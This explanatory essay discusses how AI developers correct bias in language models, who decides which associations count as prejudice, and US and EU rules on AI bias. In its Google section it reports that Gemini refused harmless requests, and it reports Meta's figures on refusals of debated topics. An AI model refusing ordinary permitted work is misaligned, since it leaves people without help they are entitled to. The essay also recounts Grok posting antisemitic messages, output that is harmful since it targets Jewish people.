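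These experiments changed prompts, not representations, so they do not directly measure the side effects of editing activations. The risk may well be greater with an edit, because a model can weigh an instruction against the rest of a question but can't recover information that an edit has removed. The Karvonen and Marks edit moves women and men to the same point along the gender direction. That is appropriate for screening CVs, but it could lead a model to answer wrongly when asked who is subject to the American military draft, which applies only to men. Their MMLU scores suggest that the edit preserves general knowledge, but they do not isolate questions of this kind. Running an edited model on the Wang questions would be an easy way to test this.

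So far, correction has worked best for narrow decisions where a person's group should not matter. It has clearly reduced racial and gender gaps in simulated interview decisions and, more modestly, gender gaps in guessing occupations from biographies. Steering has weakened the preference for standard English without removing it. There is no comparable evidence for age, religion or nationality in real decisions, or for a general-purpose model that has to screen CVs in one conversation and explain discrimination law in the next. An edit to the activations leaves the parameters unchanged, so a developer could turn it on when the model screens CVs and off when it explains the law. This would be much like output control, because the model would keep what it had learned and the developer would decide where that knowledge may influence the result.

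## Who decides which associations are wrong

Whether a developer edits a model's activations or constrains its answers, somebody has to decide which associations are prejudices. In the hiring experiments this was fairly easy, because most people agree that race and gender shouldn't affect who gets an interview. People disagree more about other associations, and some critics of correction worry more about who will control it than about whether it will fail.

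### Ideas of prejudice change

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argue that nobody can write an algorithm that identifies prejudices, because ideas of prejudice keep changing and differ between cultures. Their example is Monteith and Pettit's finding, from the Implicit Association Test, that people stigmatise mental illness more than physical illness. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found the same pattern in word embeddings and asked, "Is this a prejudice? Who determines whether it should be corrected?"

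It is hard to say what fair vectors would look like here. In the study's 2017 version, words such as "gloomy" were closer to words for temporary things, and words such as "cancer" to words for permanent ones. One reader might call this a stigma, because it suggests that depression isn't a serious illness. Another might find it hopeful, or just true of low moods. Simple arithmetic could make mental and physical illness equally close to "temporary", but that would build one reader's view of depression into the vectors.

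Leaving the decision to experts is not always safe. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A developer who had cleaned a corpus according to the medical opinion of 1970 would probably have treated the association between gay people and illness as a fact and kept it.

Still, disagreement about some associations doesn't make all of them doubtful. Few people would now defend the idea that African American names are unpleasant. An uncorrected model also tends to fall behind changing norms. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues themselves point out that developers often stop a system from learning once it is in use, so its prejudices can persist unexamined for a long time. Changing norms are therefore a better argument for reversible corrections, such as edits to a model's activations, than for no correction.

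### Companies as editors of language

In her blog post of July 2016, Bryson wrote that language changes mostly through fashion and necessity, but that some people and institutions have always changed it on purpose, including influential academics, the editors and publishers of textbooks and newspapers, and government bodies such as the Académie française. She asked whether we want technology companies to set new norms too, and whether the law would regulate them. She and her co-authors had been more interested in measuring bias, so that people could use the measurements to change their own culture deliberately. In her view, Bolukbasi and colleagues were instead proposing that AI become a source of "injected subliminal cultural change".

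People can object to engineers correcting word vectors on two grounds, secrecy and power. Readers can see a newspaper's choice of words and object to it, but people using a search engine can't see that an engineer has moved the vector for "nurse". Publishing the change would answer the objection about secrecy, and Bolukbasi and colleagues did publish their method. The objection about power is harder to answer. A reader who dislikes one newspaper's style can buy another, but thousands of programs may use the same vectors, so a mistaken correction would spread to all of them.

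Goldberg made a related point in 2021 about having models reflect the world as it should be. He wrote that "different groups believe in different things", and he considered the beliefs in the paper by Bender and colleagues North American and left-leaning. He called who decides what counts as a slur or a microaggression a huge political issue in its own right. A commenter named jvasilakes objected that people seldom ask the dominant side to declare its assumptions, such as the belief that bigger models are better. On this view, calling only the critics political favours whoever already builds the models. The objection casts doubt on the idea that an unaltered model is politically neutral, though it doesn't settle whose norms a model should follow.

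### Leaving a model alone is also a choice

Before training a model, developers choose its sources, crawler settings, languages and filters, and how often training repeats each kind of text. These choices affect what the model learns about people. For example, C4's word list did so by removing a lot of text in African American English. Hickok (2026) makes the same point about politics in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, arguing that a model trained mostly on polarised sources will give polarised answers.

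Tests such as the WEAT have also made doing nothing a more deliberate choice, because a developer can now measure many of a model's associations before releasing it and know roughly what an unaltered release will spread. Schmidt praised much about the modesty of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues on engineering social choices, but worried that it absolved engineers of responsibility. The group advised choosing corpora with little prejudice, but whoever chooses the corpus still has to decide what counts as prejudice.

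This reply shows that no option is neutral, but not that all options are equally good. Imagine a telephone poll in a country where 30% of adults are young. Only 10% of the people who answer are young. Of the young people, 70% support some proposal, compared with 40% of the others. One pollster reports the raw result:

$$0.1\times70\%+0.9\times40\%=43\%$$

A second pollster gives each age group its proper weight and publishes the weights:

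$$0.3\times70\%+0.7\times40\%=49\%$$

A third thinks the proposal deserves support and reports 60%. All three made a choice, but the second result is the most accurate. The third would misrepresent public opinion even if the proposal were excellent.

Corrections to a model differ in the same way. If a model makes 97% of nurses women in a country where the real figure is 87%, lowering its figure to 87% resembles what the second pollster did. Lowering it to 50% resembles what the third did, at least if people use the model to learn about nurses. The comparison doesn't apply to a program that ranks applicants for a nursing job, because it isn't meant to record anything, and 50% may be the right target there. In both cases, a developer needs as much reason to leave the figure at 97% as to change it.

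The unaltered figure has only a weak claim to more legitimacy than a corrected one. Millions of writers contributed to it, while a correction may come from a handful of engineers. But the developers chose how much each kind of writer would count, and none of the writers agreed to have their habits used to rank job applicants.

### Google, Meta and Musk

Companies with different politics have tried to correct what models learn from the web. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that it drew people of various races as German soldiers of 1943 and as other historical figures. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for football players or someone walking a dog may well want that range. The tuning "failed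 to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

By this account, Google's mistake was to apply an aim that was sensible for pictures of dog walkers to pictures of soldiers of a particular army, where it was wrong. Google brought back pictures of people about six months later with a newer image model, at first only for paying users. The US government later used similar examples to justify new rules.

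When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it wrote that leading language models "historically have leaned left" on debated political and social topics, and blamed the kinds of training data available on the internet. Bender and colleagues had earlier argued that web text gives too much weight to the views of the powerful. Both claims could be true, since the same corpus may well be sexist about nurses and left-leaning about taxes.

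Meta's explanation may be incomplete, however. David Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave political questionnaires to 24 chatbots and found that most leaned left. Five base models, which had not yet been trained to act as chatbots, came out close to the centre. Their answers were often incoherent, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that chatbot training may cause some of the lean.

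Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. It also reported that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 and about as often as Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. We can't tell from that comparison whether either model is neutral. In August 2025 Meta settled a lawsuit with Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist whom its chatbot had falsely connected with the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. As part of the settlement, he became an adviser to Meta on political bias in AI, so he gained a say in what counts as bias through a lawsuit, which not everyone is able to bring.

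In June 2025 Musk wrote that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. He complained that models trained on uncorrected data contain far too much garbage, and asked users of his social network X to supply facts that were politically incorrect but true.

The plan has an obvious weakness, because Grok learned from the same text it would be correcting. In the experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, having a model rewrite toxic sentences did little to reduce bias. Rewriting everything with one model would also give its makers more influence over later models than any blocklist does.

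Less than three weeks after Musk's post, Grok published antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed instructions it had added to the chatbot's prompt, including one not to fear offending politically correct people. The episode was therefore a failure to control the model's output and did not test the rewritten corpus. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, which is the closest thing to such a corpus that the public can read.

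Google wanted more diversity, while Meta and Musk wanted less of what they saw as left-wing bias. None of them thought a model should keep what it had learned from the web uncorrected.

### Neutrality in US government contracts

American presidents have disagreed about bias in much the same way. President Biden warned in his order on AI that irresponsible use of the technology had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities", according to Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI*. But when President Trump signed an order on AI purchases in July 2025, he said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

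The White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's examples of failures include a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers.

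The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to describe the world accurately, even where their training text does not. A model that wrongly told users that 97% of nurses were women would therefore need correcting just as much as one that drew Black Vikings, so the principle does not justify leaving models unaltered.

The second principle depends on what the developer intended, so a deliberate attempt to remove a prejudice might violate it, while a prejudice that a model picks up from its corpus doesn't, because nobody put it there on purpose. The only dogma the order names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which comes from one side of politics, so the rule is not very neutral itself. The order defines DEI to include concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". The WEAT is modelled on a test for what many people call unconscious bias, so a cautious contractor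 might hesitate to use it. But the definition also includes discrimination by race or sex, so a developer could argue that the order demands removing a hiring model's preference for Black or female applicants.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, turned the order into instructions in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the second principle without mentioning DEI. Agencies must ask every vendor for a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They may also ask for system prompts, details of filters and the results of bias tests, such as those using pairs of prompts on political topics. They may ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with the rules of any government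 other than the US federal government, which would include the EU and individual states. The instructions lapse after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, then had to write a contract clause. Its wording changed considerably during 2026:

| Version | What contractors had to do |
|---|---|
| March draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows both principles |
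| June draft | Ensure that it does |
| Final clause, effective 19 October | Make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and acknowledge uncertainty |

The March draft again named DEI as a dogma (Venable, *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, 2026). Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warned that the government might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as prohibited ideological content, although state laws increasingly require such tests. The June draft was stricter still, as the law firm Jenner & Block noted in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final clause drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited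 ideological content" and may suspend its use at any time.

*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and said it showed how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was less relieved. She objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people, and feared that officials might use the phrase as a pretext for refusing to work with a company.

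The GSA's retreat didn't change the order. On 20 October a Pentagon official told the department's buyers that compliance with the order and OMB's instructions was mandatory, and gave them model wording for their contracts (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The standard is so vague that much depends on who enforces it. Hickok's organisation and others warned OMB that Grok broke the government's rules. They cited output that included claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and arguments used by Holocaust deniers. The administration still kept expanding Grok's use, including on a Pentagon platform that more than 3 million people can access. Hickok is a party to this dispute, but if her account is right, officials have been much less willing to apply the rules to Grok than the order's wording suggests.

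### The European duty to look for bias

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include programs that screen job applicants, to examine their training and testing data for bias. Article 10 covers biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". Providers must take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, and the data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose.

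The requirement for representative data concerns sampling bias, so it is a standard of accuracy. The rule on discrimination is a standard of normative correctness, but developers don't have to invent it because it comes from existing laws. This is a good answer to Bryson's worry about companies setting norms. Relying on those laws also limits the rule, since discrimination law hardly applies to a story generator that makes every nurse a woman. Article 10 also covers only high-risk systems, so it does not require the maker of a general-purpose model to search its whole corpus for prejudice.

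Suppose a program gives lower scores to job applicants with African names because of associations nobody put there deliberately. The European rule requires the provider to look for this bias and act on it. The American neutrality principle would probably not apply, because the developer didn't intend the bias. The truth-seeking principle would not clearly apply either, because a score isn't an answer to a factual question. American employment law might still prohibit the result, but the order on AI adds little.

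To find such a bias, a developer may need to know people's ethnicity, health or religion, and European data protection law restricts the use of such data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act partly to address this. The European Commission had proposed letting the providers and users of all AI systems and models process such data to find and correct bias, according to a summary on IPEX, an information exchange for EU parliaments. In January 2026 two EU data protection bodies asked to limit this permission to what was strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported.

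The final text keeps that limit. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, developers may use sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. They must protect this data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The permission also extends beyond high-risk systems. Developers will struggle to follow a rule against bias if they can't measure it, so this change may matter more in practice than the original duty.

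The same regulation postponed the duty itself. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for hiring and similar uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason is that European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards meant to show developers how to comply. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Until the others appear, developers have no official standard for how thoroughly to examine a dataset or how much bias may remain.

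### Disclosure, choice and public votes

Disclosure is the least demanding way to limit the power of whoever corrects a model. The American order lets vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by revealing the system prompt, the specifications or evaluation results. Buyers could then see a correction and object to it, which would make it less "subliminal". But disclosure doesn't settle which associations are wrong, and its value depends on the details.

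Hickok complains that OMB set no minimum level of detail. xAI first released Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's risks. The card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias". In its card for GPT-5, OpenAI says little more about the training text than that it comes from "diverse datasets". Vendors also test their own models, and users' complaints usually go to the vendor instead of the government. Hickok proposes public registers of the AI systems that agencies buy, independent evaluations and a public way to report problems. She interviewed more than 20 people who buy technology for public bodies, and all of them wanted independent evaluations.

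The EU already requires the makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the web domains that supplied the most text. From this, outsiders can learn something about whose writing a model was trained on. But such a summary would not have shown how differently the text in C4 describes Jewish and Arab people. Dodge and colleagues could measure that difference only because they had the text itself.

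Another possibility is to offer several models with different norms, so that nobody has to accept one company's idea of prejudice. Goldberg's suggestion that two kinds of model may both be valid is consistent with this, and OMB encourages agencies to ask for tools that let them add their own instructions to a model. But most people probably keep a product's default settings, so the maker's choice of defaults would still matter a great deal.

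Letting users choose a model's norms is much easier to defend for fiction and historical research than for decisions about other people. A novelist who picks a model with the prejudices of 1930 mostly affects her own book, but an employer who picks one that undervalues disabled applicants harms people who had no say in the choice.

A third approach is to ask the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They kept rules that had support across groups with different opinions, then trained one model on these and another on rules Anthropic had written. The two sets overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias than the other in all nine categories of BBQ, the test Anthropic later used in its steering experiments, and did about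 as well on language and mathematics.

This shows that ordinary people can write rules that developers can use. But keeping only rules with broad support leaves out the hardest cases, where groups disagree, and a developer who has to choose a target can't leave those out.

If the disagreement is about a single number, voting can still produce a stable result. Suppose that 30% of voters want a model to call nurses "she" 50% of the time, 45% want 87% to match the workforce, and 25% want 92% to match web text. If everyone prefers the option closest to their own, 87% beats 50% by 70 votes to 30, and beats 92% by 75 to 25. The median voter theorem says that the middle position wins every two-way vote like this, when all the options lie on a line. The theorem does not apply to votes on many associations at once, where each option may lose to some other.

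A vote also cannot settle who should take part in it. Kazemi and colleagues found that Americans and Indians disagree about whether secretaries are usually women. A worldwide vote would therefore give at least one of the two countries a default that most of its people find wrong, while separate national votes would require a model that behaves differently in each country.
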